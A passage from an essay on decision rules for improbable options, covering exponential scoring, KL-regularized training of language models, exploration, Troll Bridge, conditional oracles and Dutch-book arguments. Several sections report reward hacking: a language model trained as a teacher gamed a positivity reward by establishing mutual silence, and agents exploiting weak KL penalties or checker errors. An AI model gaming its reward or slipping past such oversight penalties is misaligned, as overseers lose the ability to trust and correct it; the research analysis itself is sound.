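Exponential scoring also depends on how finely the chooser describes her options. Suppose a is eating at a particular restaurant with k equally good tables, each of which she is equally likely to pick. If she counts each table as a separate option, each has probability P(a)/k and the same expectation as a, so its log score is lower by log k.

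With λ = 10, the log score is 5.89 for a and 4.20 for b. Splitting a into six equally likely tables is enough to reverse the order, because each table's log score is lower than a's by log 6, or 1.79, which leaves 4.10. She then chooses b, although the restaurant is no different and she was still 90% likely to eat there.

The threshold rule has the same weakness. If she splits b into ten equal variants, each has a probability of 0.00999, and a limit of 0.01 excludes them all. Under the plain rule, this split makes no difference because each variant has the same expectation as b.

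Tilted sampling is also unaffected if the variants are equally good. Each of the k variants has 1/k of the original score, so together they have the same total chance as before. But suppose she divides b into two equally probable variants with expectations of 0.40 and 0.90, which average 0.65. With λ = 10, their scores add up to about six times b's original score.

That increase is reasonable if she can choose between the variants, since she can then favour the better one. But if the variants differ in something she doesn't control, such as the weather, she has in effect moved the exponential inside the expectation, and so acts as though she could influence her luck.

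Splitting causes the most trouble when options lie on a continuous scale. If she can bid any amount in an auction, every exact amount may have probability zero, and then all her options score zero. She could use probability densities instead, but densities depend on the scale. The highest-scoring bid may change if she measures bids by their logarithms rather than in dollars. Tilted sampling gives the same chances on both scales.

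A decision-maker can make exponential scoring usable by fixing a list of options beforehand, but her choice then depends partly on how she drew up the list.

### Feeding the new probabilities back

After using tilted sampling, a chooser might update her option probabilities to match it and then tilt again. If the conditional expectations stay the same, each round multiplies every option's probability by exp(λE[U|a]), apart from a factor common to all options. After n rounds, the probabilities are proportional to

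P(a) × exp(nλE[U|a]).

Repeating the procedure n times therefore has the same effect as doing it once with λ multiplied by n. With λ = 10, the chance of c is 0.002 after one round, 0.375 after three and 0.994 after five. The original penalty soon stops mattering, and she ends up following the plain rule again.

Keeping the expectations fixed is a mistake in the lucky-world example, because R's expectation falls as she starts to take R in ordinary worlds too. She would discover this if she re-estimated the expectations after each round. If she instead kept using 0.8, then after five rounds with λ = 10 she would be more likely to take R than N.

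The same calculation applies to a common way of training language models. Developers reward a model for good responses and subtract a penalty for its relative entropy from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before this training. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best policy for this objective is again tilted sampling, where P is the reference model's distribution and 1/λ is the weight of the penalty.

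Some developers periodically replace the reference model, which the trained model is penalized for departing from, with the latest trained model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that if each round reaches its optimum, the policy after i rounds is the same as the best policy with the original reference and the penalty's weight divided by i. In their experiments on a summarization task, gradually reducing the penalty worked better than keeping it constant, but replacing the reference worked better still. They attribute the advantage of replacing the reference to the penalty keeping the model close to the good region it found in the previous round.

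*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats repeatedly replacing the reference model as an advantage, because it lets developers use a strong penalty for departing from the reference in each round and still reach the optimum. With a fixed reference, the penalty must be weak for the model to come close to the highest possible reward, but a weak penalty also allows large departures from the reference. In one of the paper's constructions, the reference model gives the best response a probability of at least 1/6, yet a standard training method first drives that probability close to zero while the average reward rises.

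This is an advantage only if the expectations are trustworthy. Huang and colleagues want the model to reach the highest reward, but a chooser who adopted exponential scoring because some of her expectations were misleading would lose its protection in the same way.

Repetition never restores an option with probability zero, because zero times any finite number is zero. Shu and colleagues draw the same conclusion about language models, which cannot recover responses that a fixed reference model never gives. An option with a probability of 10^−12, however, can recover. Suppose its expectation is 1 and the only alternative has 0.5. With λ = 10, each round multiplies the odds in its favour by e^5, or about 148, and it becomes the more likely option after six rounds.

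The problem is worse if she picks the top-scoring option instead of sampling. Once she updates her probabilities to match that rule, the top option has probability 1 and every other option has probability 0. She then keeps making the same choice whether or not it was good.

### The same numbers from different causes

These drawbacks might be acceptable if exponential scoring reliably rejected the right options, but it doesn't, because the score depends only on P(a) and E[U|a], which don't indicate why an option's expectation is high.

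In the lucky-world example, R's expectation is high only because of luck, while in the variant described earlier R yields 0.8 in every world. Each option has the same probability and expectation in both versions, so its exponential score is also the same. Whatever λ she uses, she therefore takes R in both versions or rejects it in both. By rejecting it, she gains 0.1 on average in the original example and loses almost 0.2 in the variant.

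No other penalty based on the same two numbers can distinguish the versions, and neither can the threshold rule or the plain rule. The versions differ in how probable a lucky world is given each option. If her model includes luck, it already contains these probabilities, but the score doesn't use them.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, considers two images that are equally probable under the reference model. The ratio of their tilted probabilities depends only on the difference in measured reward, so tilting favours the worse image if the measure ranks it higher. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training with automatic checkers that make mistakes. A relative-entropy penalty limits how far the system can move from the reference, but not in which direction. The penalty can keep exploitation of the checker's mistakes rare if exploitation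 was already rare under the reference.

Choosing λ carefully cannot always separate good improbable options from bad ones. In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose the agent correctly expects a utility of 0.5 from taking the five and 1 from taking the ten, but assigns a probability of only 10^−12 to taking the ten. It takes the ten only if 0.5 × λ is greater than log(10^12), so λ must be above about 55.3. Rejecting R in the lucky-world example requires λ to be below about 46.7, so no single λ gives the right answer in both cases.

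This conflict depends on the figures. If the probability of taking the ten were one in a million, any λ between about 27.6 and 46.7 would work in both cases. But to choose such a λ, she would need to know in advance how improbable her good options might be. The two versions of the lucky-world example pose a more serious problem, because no λ separates them, no matter what she knows about typical probabilities.

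*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a similar dilemma in training. A weak penalty for departing from the reference behaviour lets the trained system exploit errors in the reward, but a strong penalty prevents the system from becoming much better if the reference behaviour is poor.

### The score as a hedge

A defender of exponential scoring can accept all this and present the score as a hedge for choosers who can't tell whether an option caused its good result. A chooser who could tell would use that knowledge directly and would not need the score. For those who can't, improbability is a warning sign, because selection can raise the expectation of a rare option much further than that of a common one.

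How well the hedge works depends on how often high expectations are due to selection. Suppose she knows R's two numbers but not which version of the example she is in. Let q be her probability that R itself yields 0.8. If she takes R instead of N, she gains 0.197 with probability q and loses 0.1 with probability 1 − q, so she should reject R if q is below about 0.34. The hedge is therefore worthwhile if selection accounts for at least two-thirds of such cases, and harmful if it accounts for much less.

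The definition of the score doesn't give a value for q. When she chooses λ, she implicitly guesses q for all her options at once. If she has evidence about q for a particular option, she would do better to use it in the calculation above.

Exponential scoring also works as a hedge only if the choice it falls back on is acceptable. It favours whatever was probable beforehand, which is reasonable for an agent with good habits. If an agent is almost certain to make a terrible choice, exponential scoring would only reinforce that choice.

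*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the relative-entropy penalty a "last-resort hedge" against errors in a measured reward. The penalty limits the damage from these errors but doesn't correct them, and the paper recommends improving the reward itself. Likewise, it is better to correct misleading conditional expectations than to hedge against them. The hedge is easiest to defend when the chooser has no practical way to correct them, but that is also when she knows least about how to set λ.

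### When the small probabilities are wrong

Exponential scoring also assumes that P(a) is roughly correct, which is hard to check for rare options. If a model gives an option a probability of one in a thousand when the correct figure is one in a billion, the error is only about 0.001. With λ = 10, however, it lowers the penalty from 2.07 to 0.69, which can change which option is chosen.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that errors of this kind can defeat the penalty. They consider an agent that maximizes an imperfect utility function while staying close, in relative entropy, to a learned imitation of trusted people. This is meant to keep the agent from doing anything those people would never do.

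An agent can be close in relative entropy to an imitation of the trusted people and still be far from the people themselves. Suppose the people never take a certain action, but the imitation gives it a small positive probability. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero relative entropy from the imitation but infinite relative entropy from the people. Training the imitation to predict the people well does not rule this out, because giving a small probability to something they never do barely lowers its predictive accuracy.

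Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows how an agent could exploit these small probabilities. The imitation is an idealized Bayesian predictor that assigns some weight to every computable hypothesis about how the people behave, and more weight to those with shorter programs.

1. Take any hypothesis that fits the people's past behaviour. Now change it so that, after some event that has never happened before, the people switch to a policy with nearly the highest possible utility.
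2. The changed hypothesis fits the past equally well, because the event has not yet happened. Its program is longer only by the instructions needed to recognize the event and find the new policy. If these take D bits, the changed hypothesis keeps at least 2^(−D) times the weight of the original.
3. Once the event happens, the imitation therefore gives the new policy at least about that much weight. An agent that switches to this policy pays a relative-entropy cost of at most about D bits for the rest of its lifetime, because it pays only for switching.

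If the event is simple to describe, D can be small even though the trusted people would never behave this way. The agent only has to wait for such an event. More data about the people helps very little. The simplest event that has not yet occurred becomes more complex over time, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

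In the lucky-world example, R's probability of 0.0001 accurately describes her past choices, and the only mistake is using R's expectation. In Cohen and colleagues' argument, by contrast, the imitation gives a harmful policy too much probability, so the penalty for that policy is too small.

Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model to play a teacher in conversation with a simulated student. The reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive, and an empty reply scored a middling 0.5. They limited the total relative entropy from the original model to 10 or 20 natural-logarithm units per conversation. With the larger limit, the model used much of the allowance early on to establish a pattern in which teacher and student said nothing, then continued the pattern while adding little relative entropy. With the smaller limit, it did this only part of the time. Another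 language model rated the original teacher better in about 89% of comparisons under the larger limit and about 85% under the smaller one.

With a limit of 10 units, the agent can settle on behaviour that the original model gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 human conversations in the training data includes a teacher who stays silent in this way. They conclude that the model probably overestimates how likely simple but unusual behaviour is, and that training amplifies the error.

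The experiment supports part of the theoretical argument. Silence was simple and earned a high reward, but its optimality did not make it simple, so the experiment did not test the claim that nearly optimal policies tend to be simple. The theorem also concerns an idealized predictor that no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The results still weaken the case for relying on a learned P, because the penalty is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where a hedge would be most useful.

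Their proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitation, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis gives it. If the correct hypothesis is among these, the imitation never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do. An action they would never take then has probability zero, and the agent would incur an infinite penalty for taking it. Options with probability zero never return, which harms an agent in the 5-and-10 problem but is an advantage here.

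The pessimistic probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help with probability equal to the difference. In unfamiliar situations it may have to ask every time, although an earlier theorem implies that the probability of asking approaches zero in the long run. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute this imitation.

A later paper, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), drops the penalty for improbable actions and changes the agent's expectations instead. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model also allows a very bad reward of −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little from an unfamiliar situation but could lose a lot. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

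Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own optimizing policy never brings about any sufficiently simple kind of event unless a mentor has done so before. The required L doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event, so 20 more bits require an L about a million times as large. The agent avoids harmless novelties as well as dangerous ones, so it may be unable to achieve good results that its mentors could not. The guarantee also depends on the mentors, because it doesn't rule out kinds of harm they have already caused. Like the pessimistic imitator, the agent is not computable in its ideal form.

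## Exploration, limits and counterfactuals as alternatives

Exponential scoring leaves a misleading conditional expectation as it is and penalizes the option for being improbable. Other remedies try to correct the expectation. The simplest is exploration, which makes the chooser take every option now and then. Another defines the expectation through nearby probability distributions in which every option has some chance of being chosen. A third replaces E[U|a] with a different account of what would happen if she took a.

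### Forced exploration

A chooser with n options can, with a small probability ε, ignore her ranking and pick an option at random. Every option then has a probability of at least ε/n, so every conditional expectation exists. Agents that reason by proof can use a related device, the *chicken rule*, under which the agent immediately takes any option that it can prove it will not take. If the agent's logic is sound, it never finds such a proof, so the rule never makes it take an option.

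Exploration removes the obstacle that Garrabrant found in the 5-and-10 problem. His dominant trader could keep the expected utility of the $10 near zero without losing money, because the market cancelled every contract about the $10. If the agent explores with ε = 0.01, it takes the $10 about once in 200 choices. The trader then has to pay 1 on each contract for that choice, having sold it for almost nothing. A trader who sells one contract per choice and starts with 50 units of money runs out after about 10,000 choices. Other traders can then correct the price, and the agent starts taking the $10. From then on, exploration makes it take the $5 about once in 200 choices, which lowers its average utility by 0.0025 per choice.

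Exploration also corrects the lucky-world example, in which R's expectation of 0.8 came from selection. Suppose the chooser explores with probability 0.02 and then picks N or R with equal chances. R's option probability rises to about 0.0101, and about 99% of that comes from exploration, which is unrelated to whether the world is lucky. R's conditional expectation falls to 0.506, while N's stays at 0.603. In the variant where R yields 0.8 in every world, its average under exploration is still 0.8. Exploration therefore separates the two versions, just as a randomized trial separates a drug's effect from the health of the people who choose to take it. No penalty based on P(a) and E[U|a] could separate them.

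This works only if exploration outweighs the other causes of the choice. With these numbers, the plain rule favours N only if the probability that exploration leads to R is above about 0.0002, twice the probability that luck does. A chooser whose model records when she explores can avoid this requirement by looking only at those occasions.

A low exploration rate also leaves the expectation sensitive to small mistakes. The essay *Musings on Exploration* points to a theorem about estimators with limited computing power, in which the error of a conditional estimate grows as its condition becomes rarer. The error grows because the sum of P(w) × U(w) is divided by P(a). An error of 0.0001 in the sum changes the conditional expectation by 0.02 if P(a) is 0.005, but by 1 if P(a) is 0.0001. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* gives the same reason for not relying on conditional expectations for options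 that an agent almost certainly won't take.

### Irreversible options

The main objection in *Musings on Exploration* is that some options are too dangerous to try even once. Its examples include launching a nuclear arsenal and flying downward when close to the ground. An agent that explores a fatal option with probability 0.0001 per choice has a 63% chance of taking it within 10,000 choices and a 99% chance within 50,000.

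Exploring less and less often does not solve this. If the chance of exploring on the nth choice is 1/n, the agent explores only about 14 times in its first million choices, but it never stops exploring, so it eventually takes a fatal option if there is one. If the chance is 1/n² from the second choice onwards, the agent explores only finitely many times, but there is a 50% chance that it never explores. Any schedule of independent random exploration that is certain to correct every false belief is also certain to make the agent take a fatal option if one exists.

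The essay instead proposes exploring only when the information is worth the risk. Suppose an agent in the repeated 5-and-10 problem thinks there is a 1% chance that the $10 yields 1 and a 99% chance that it yields nothing. Trying the $10 once gives up 0.49 on average, since the $5 yields 0.5 for certain. If the $10 yields 1, the agent gains an extra 0.5 on every later choice, so the expected gain over n later choices is 0.005n. The trial is worthwhile if n is more than 98. If the agent also sees a 0.1% chance that taking the $10 ends all later rewards, it needs at least 109 later choices. If it puts that chance at 1% or more, it never tries the $10.

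Exploring for information also fails in some cases. An agent that chooses only once has no later choices to inform, so it has no reason to explore, and any misleading expectation goes uncorrected. An agent that is certain the $10 yields nothing also sees no value in testing that belief. The essay acknowledges a more extreme case, which it credits to Leike and Hutter, in which an idealized learner starts out nearly convinced that any departure from one fixed course of action leads to hell, and so follows that course forever.

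The essay suggests that the agent ask a human whenever it suspects a trap, and says that most imaginary traps should leave evidence elsewhere. For example, people can learn from small tests what a large nuclear exchange would do. A commenter thinks this is too optimistic, because some hypotheses predict well until a critical moment and then diverge, so earlier evidence cannot rule them out. The same commenter doubts that any agent could reliably handle every trap, and thinks a realistic aim is to choose well given our own beliefs.

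Another complaint in the essay is that exploration splits the decision rule in two, because the agent maximizes expected utility except when it explores. By the agent's own estimates, the same policy without exploration would do better, so an agent able to rewrite itself would delete the exploration step. One reply in the comments is that an agent would keep the step if it understood the step's purpose. An agent that deleted the chicken rule, for example, might lose its ability to reason about the options it doesn't take. The reply makes sense for the chicken rule, which does no harm if the agent never has to act on it. It is weaker for random exploration in a single choice, where exploring lowers the agent's expected utility and the agent has no later choice in which to use what it learns.

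### Outcomes that depend on why she acts

Even safe exploration can mislead, because it shows what happens when the chooser takes an option at random, and taking it deliberately may have a different result.

In Newcomb's problem, for example, suppose the predictor knows how she usually chooses but cannot foresee when she will explore. If she usually takes both boxes, the opaque box is empty, so she gets $1,000, or nothing when she explores by taking only the opaque box. If she usually takes only the opaque box, she gets $1 million, or $1,001,000 when she explores by taking both. Taking both looks $1,000 better in either case, so she ends up taking both boxes and getting $1,000.

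Exploration has cut the correlation between her choice and the prediction, just as it cut the correlation between R and luck. A causal decision theorist welcomes both results. For an evidential decision theorist who wanted only to fill in missing expectations, exploration has done more than she wanted, because it has also changed her answer to a problem in which neither option was rare to begin with.

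In the *Troll Bridge* problem, exploration itself causes the harm. An agent can stay on its side of a river for a utility of 0.5 or cross a bridge for a utility of 1. If it crosses because of an exploration step, a troll blows up the bridge and the utility is 0. An agent that starts out pessimistic about crossing crosses only when it explores, so it finds that crossing yields 0 every time, even though crossing deliberately would have yielded 1.

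*Musings on Exploration* rejects exploration on other grounds but defends it here. A troll could target almost any method of learning about untried options, including a person's thought that it might be fun to do something unusual. Because the troll takes away the ability to run a randomized trial, expecting good performance is unreasonable. Abram Demski, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, agrees that this version is merely unfair, and notes that an initially optimistic agent will cross and keep crossing.

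Demski takes the logical version more seriously. In that version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent. If the agent could prove that crossing is bad, it would cross only if its reasoning were inconsistent, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. Crossing would therefore be bad if the agent could prove it was, and by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it. The agent therefore doesn't cross, whatever it believed beforehand, even though crossing would have been safe.

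### Taylor's conditional oracles

Forced exploration makes the chooser actually take bad options. In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Taylor gets a similar benefit without the agent ever exploring. The idea comes from noticing that the agent certain to take the $5 is in an extremely unstable position, because its conditional expectations are exactly right as soon as it gives the $10 any positive probability.

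The construction uses a finite set of programs that can toss coins and consult an oracle. Each program eventually stops and returns 0 or 1.

1. A *conditional oracle* takes four programs, m₁, n₁, m₂ and n₂. It answers 1 or 0 to the question of whether m₁ is more likely to return 1, given that n₁ does, than m₂ is, given that n₂ does.
2. A *conditional oracle distribution* Q gives each possible oracle a probability. It is *fully mixed* if all these probabilities are positive.
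3. Q *weakly leads to* Q′ if oracles drawn from Q′ correctly describe how the programs behave with oracles drawn from Q. Under Q, let x be P(m₁ = 1 and n₁ = 1) × P(n₂ = 1), and let y be P(m₂ = 1 and n₂ = 1) × P(n₁ = 1). If x > y, oracles from Q′ must answer 1 with certainty. If x < y, they must answer 0. If x = y, they may answer anything.
4. Q *leads to* Q′ if there are fully mixed distributions Q₁, Q₂, … that approach Q, each weakly leading to a partner, and the partners approach Q′. Q also leads to any weighted average of distributions reached in this way.
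5. Q is *reflective* if it leads to itself.

The comparison of x and y avoids dividing by the probability of a condition. But if n₁ or n₂ never returns 1, both products are zero and the oracle may answer anything, which is how the agent can get stuck on the $5. The fourth definition removes this freedom by allowing only answers that are limits of correct answers in cases where every condition has positive probability. Taylor uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a reflective distribution always exists.

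In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose the world program returns 1 if the agent takes the $10 and 0 if it takes the $5. The agent asks the oracle whether the program is more likely to return 1 given the $10 than given the $5, and takes the $10 if the oracle answers 1. Taylor proves that the agent takes the $10 with probability 1 under every reflective distribution Q.

1. Take any of the fully mixed distributions that approach Q. It includes some oracles that answer 1 and some that answer 0, so the agent takes each bill with positive probability.
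2. Both conditional probabilities therefore exist. The world program returns 1 with probability 1 given the $10 and with probability 0 given the $5. This is true even if the agent takes the $10 only once in a billion times.
3. The partner distribution must therefore answer 1 with certainty.
4. A limit of distributions that answer 1 with certainty does so too, and so does any average of such limits. Because Q is reflective, it is one of these averages, so the agent takes the $10.

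Taylor compares this to *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium* in game theory, which requires strategies to remain sensible when players have a tiny chance of making a mistake.

Taylor acknowledges that the nearby distributions are not themselves reflective. In a nearby distribution, the agent takes the $5 only because the oracle has given it a wrong answer. These errors can be made arbitrarily rare, but whenever the agent takes the $5, one has occurred. This does no harm in the 5-and-10 problem, because the world program does not itself use the oracle's answers. A program that penalized the agent for acting on a wrong answer would make the untaken option look bad, much as the troll does, and Taylor leaves open whether a version of Troll Bridge defeats the construction.

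Taylor notes that the counterfactuals in other approaches also have problems, though different ones. In a causal counterfactual, something like magic forces the agent's action in violation of physical law. In one logical approach, the counterfactual is a model in which a false statement, such as "arithmetic is inconsistent", is true.

A different problem arises with more than two options, which Taylor handles with a chain of two-way choices. Each stage either takes an option or passes control to the next stage. Suppose the first stage can take a utility of 0 or pass, and the second can take 0.5 or 1. The second stage should take 1, but in one reflective distribution it always takes 0.5. In nearby distributions, the rare oracles that make the second stage choose 1 may mostly also make the first stage choose 0. If 90% of them do, the expected utility conditional on choosing 1 is only 0.1, so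 the second stage prefers 0.5. Taylor found this problem after publishing the construction and describes it as an irrational threat that matters even though its probability is zero.

Here selection again works against a good option. Taking a limit guarantees that the expectation exists, but its value depends on what else is true in the rare cases used to take the limit. A similar problem arises when two of these agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma. They consult the same oracle, so their mistakes can be correlated. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both possible equilibria, so the limit does not determine what each player should expect from cooperating.

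### Regression on the chances of acting

Vanessa Kosoy's proposal concerns an agent that is itself a randomizing program and is uncertain about what its own code does. In each world that it considers possible, the program takes option a with some chance p(a), and the world has a utility u, which in the example below is the average over the program's coin tosses. Kosoy assigns each option a number v(a), chosen so that the sum of p(a) × v(a) predicts u with the smallest average squared error. This is ordinary linear regression, with v(a) in the role of "the utility if the program did a". The solution satisfies, for each option a,

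sum over b of E[p(a) × p(b)] × v(b) = E[u × p(a)].

Suppose there are two equally probable worlds. In one, the program takes a with chance 0.8 and b with chance 0.2, and u is 0.8. In the other, the chances are 0.4 and 0.6, and u is 0.4. The regression gives v(a) = 1 and v(b) = 0, and these values predict both utilities exactly. The most obvious extension of the conditional expectation, E[u × p(a)] / E[p(a)], gives 0.67 for a and 0.5 for b. It understates the difference between a and b because b's value includes utility from worlds in which the program mostly does a. If the program's choice is certain in every world, the regression gives the usual conditional expectation.

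The regression has a unique solution only if the matrix of averages E[p(a) × p(b)] is invertible. An option with zero probability in every world violates this condition, and so does a fixed exploration rate. Suppose a program in the 5-and-10 problem takes the $5 with chance 0.995 and the $10 with chance 0.005 in every world. Its average utility is 0.5025, which is consistent with the correct values of 0.5 and 1, but also with 0.505 for the $5 and 0 for the $10. With the second pair, the program would keep preferring the $5. Regression can identify the value of an option only if the chance of taking it varies from world to world.

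Options with near-zero probability are also a problem here. Kosoy bounds how far two good estimators of v can disagree when they have limited computing power, and the bound grows with the fifth power of a number γ. If the program's choice is certain in every world, γ must be at least 1/P(a) for the least probable option. At a probability of 0.01, the fifth power is at least 10 billion, so the bound is useful only when the underlying errors shrink very fast.

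### An environment for testing counterfactuals

An online writer who goes by Nisan asks how one could tell whether an agent's counterfactuals are good. In Nisan's environment, the agent reports, for each action, a probability distribution over the utility it would get. The environment then usually carries out the action with the highest reported expectation, but with a small probability ε it makes the agent explore by carrying out a random action instead. The agent knows the correct joint probabilities of everything that happens, including its own behaviour, and it makes an observation that may reveal whether it is about to explore. Its score depends on the utility it gets and on the accuracy of its report for the action carried out.

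An agent that ignores the observation can rely on exploration and compute conditional expectations in the usual way, but it loses the other information in the observation. If it uses the observation, it may learn that this is not an exploration round. Exploration then no longer helps, because the actions the agent won't take have probability zero and their conditional expectations are again undefined.

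The accuracy score cannot detect every bad counterfactual. For example, an agent in the 5-and-10 problem might always learn whether it is exploring. On ordinary rounds, it reports 0.5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10, and the environment carries out the action of taking the $5. On exploration rounds, it reports the true values. Its accuracy is perfect because its report for the action carried out is always correct. The mistake shows up only in its utility, which is low because it almost always takes the $5.

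### Betting against a mistaken expectation

If accuracy on the chosen option doesn't constrain the expectations for the other options, perhaps betting does. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that someone accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the classic theorem that anyone whose betting rates violate the laws of probability is vulnerable to one. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, construct a similar trap for causal decision theory. Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* gives a version that applies to any chooser whose causal and conditional expectations differ.

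Demski's first example uses the story of Death in Damascus. A causal chooser picks each city with probability 0.5 and, while choosing, thinks she has a 50% chance of escaping, so she pays 1 for a bet that pays 3 if she survives. Once she has acted, she treats her choice as evidence of where Death is and sees almost no chance of surviving. She then sells the bet back for 0.5, losing 0.5 whether she lives or dies.

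Demski's later version reverses the order of the bets and works for a single option a. Let C(a) be the agent's causal expected utility for a, and suppose that E[U|a] is higher.

1. Before she chooses, a bookmaker offers her a contract that pays U − C(a) if she takes a and nothing otherwise. If the difference is negative, she pays it.
2. She values the contract by her ordinary probabilities, at P(a) × (E[U|a] − C(a)). She buys it for any lower price.
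3. While she is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy it back for a smaller sum. She now uses the causal calculation. If she takes a, the contract's expected payment is C(a) − C(a), or zero. If she takes anything else, it pays nothing. She sells.
4. The bookmaker's offer adds the same amount to every option, so it does not affect which one she takes. Whatever she does, she has lost the difference between the two prices.

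If C(a) is higher than E[U|a], the bookmaker reverses the signs.

In the lucky-world example, R has a conditional expectation of 0.8, a causal expectation of 0.503 and a probability of 0.0001. A chooser who holds all three figures values the contract at the probability times the gap between the expectations, 0.0001 × 0.297, or 0.0000297. The bookmaker can sell it for 0.00002, buy it back for 0.00001 and keep 0.00001. The bookmaker could extract at most just under 0.0000297. If R had a probability of 0.5 and the same gap, the limit would be 0.1485.

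Demski points out that the possible loss is proportional to the option's probability, so differences between the two expectations become "smoothly more and more tenable" as the option becomes rarer. The table shows the loss for a gap of 0.297 and the largest gap she can have if she is willing to risk losing at most 0.001.

| Option probability | Largest loss with a gap of 0.297 | Largest gap with a loss of 0.001 |
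|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1485 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.00297 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000297 | 10 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.0000000003 | 1,000,000 |

If utilities run from 0 to 1, no gap can exceed 1, so at a probability of 0.001 or less she loses at most 0.001 whatever she believes about the option. The gap may grow as the option becomes rarer, but if utility is normally distributed, it grows too slowly to offset the lower probability. With a standard deviation of 1, a one-in-a-million option has a conditional expectation at most 5.26 above the average. If the causal expectation is close to the average, the loss is at most about 0.000005.

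One commenter doubted that the argument applies to rare options at all. In their example, an agent gets 0 for going left and −10 for going right, and it almost never goes right unless a cosmic ray has damaged it, which lowers its payoff by another 1,000. To exploit the difference, a bookmaker seems to need the agent to go right. But if a bet were large enough to make going right attractive, going right would be an ordinary choice and no longer a sign of damage. Demski replies with an example that uses smaller bets, in which a damaging ray has a probability of one in a million. The agent pays a millionth of a unit for a bet that pays 2 if it goes right and has been hit. While choosing, it accepts a tenth of a millionth to cancel the bet. It goes left as before and has lost nine tenths of a millionth.

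The chooser sells the contract back whichever option she considers, and if she will always sell it at a loss, she should not have bought it. This answers another objection, that she may reasonably change her mind between the two trades because she learns which option she is considering.

Forced exploration raises a harder objection. Suppose exploration is the only reason she ever takes a. She sells the contract as part of the option she selects deliberately, where it is worthless anyway. When exploration overrides her selection, she may still hold the contract and collect on it, so the bookmaker has no guaranteed profit. Demski answers that causal decision theory still *recommends* selling the contract, whichever option she considers, and that a theory of rational choice can be judged by its advice even to agents who don't always follow it. This reply criticizes the theory but doesn't show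 that a chooser who explores suffers a sure loss.

### What the shrinking loss means for each remedy

The shrinking loss supports the suspicion behind exponential scoring that a rare option's expectation may be badly wrong, since betting does little to correct it. But it doesn't support the size of the charge. The gap that betting leaves uncorrected grows in proportion to 1/P(a), while the charge grows only with the logarithm of 1/P(a). With λ = 10, making an option 100 times rarer adds 0.46 to the charge but multiplies the gap by 100. The threshold rule fits this pattern somewhat better, since for utilities within a fixed range there is a probability below which betting imposes no useful limit. The tolerated loss would determine the threshold, but she still has to choose that loss.

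Exploration sets a minimum on how much a mistaken expectation can cost. With two options and ε = 0.01, each has a probability of at least 0.005, so a gap of 0.297 could cost up to about 0.0015, provided she can also trade on explored choices. Raising ε makes mistakes cost more but also makes her take bad options more often.

Betting arguments do not support Taylor's limits. The possible loss shrinks to zero along the sequence of nearby distributions, and at zero probability no contract about the option has any price. The reason to use the limiting expectation is that it is robust to small errors, and a chooser who rejected it would not lose money. Betting cannot resolve an undetermined regression either. In the 5-and-10 example, both pairs of values predict an average utility of 0.5025, so no bet on that average can distinguish them.

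Demski also concludes that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones in real situations, but that an agent should not calculate them from the conditional ones. This separation is meant to deal with Troll Bridge. An agent whose counterfactual expectation for crossing is high can cross even supposing it has proved that crossing is bad. The Löbian argument then fails, no such proof exists, and the conditional expectation can also be high. Demski has not yet constructed a theory with this property.

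One difficulty is how such an agent would learn. Demski imagines a repeated Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box holds $1 and a perfect predictor puts $10 in the opaque box if the agent will take only that box. Traders bet on what each choice would bring. The agent takes only the opaque box and gets $10. Traders who reason causally conclude that taking both boxes would have brought $11. A trader who had correctly bet that taking both would bring $1 loses money, because the agent settles the bet by its own beliefs, which no observation ever contradicts.

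To fix this, Demski suggests refunding bets about any option the agent doesn't take. The correct trader then keeps her money. But refunds also protected the dominant trader in Garrabrant's construction, so Demski expects that an agent using refunded bets would still need the chicken rule.

A disagreement between the two expectations can be a reason to try the option. If a far-sighted agent's causal calculation gives R 0.503 and its conditional expectation gives 0.8, a few trials would show which figure to act on, and the agent could use the answer in every later choice. Demski conjectures that the two expectations converge for such an agent if it knows that its environment contains no traps. An agent that fears a trap, or that will face the choice only once, lacks this incentive to experiment. If the option is improbable enough, that agent can keep either figure and lose almost nothing on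 bets.

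## Estimates from data, forecasters and markets

So far, the chooser has calculated E[U|a] from a model she already had. More often she has to estimate it from records of what happened when someone took the option, or from other people's forecasts. Both sources are poor for improbable options, because there are few records of them and forecasters have little reason to study them.

### Dividing two uncertain figures

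Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1. To find E[U|a], the chooser divides the *restricted expectation*, which is the sum of P(w) × U(w) over the worlds in which she takes a, by P(a). She may have either figure wrong. Write N and P for the correct figures and N′ and P′ for her estimates, each within e of the correct one. The error in the ratio is

N′/P′ − N/P = (N′ − N)/P + (N′/P′) × (P − P′)/P.

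If the estimated ratio N′/P′ is between 0 and 1, each term on the right is at most e/P, so the total error is at most 2e/P(a).

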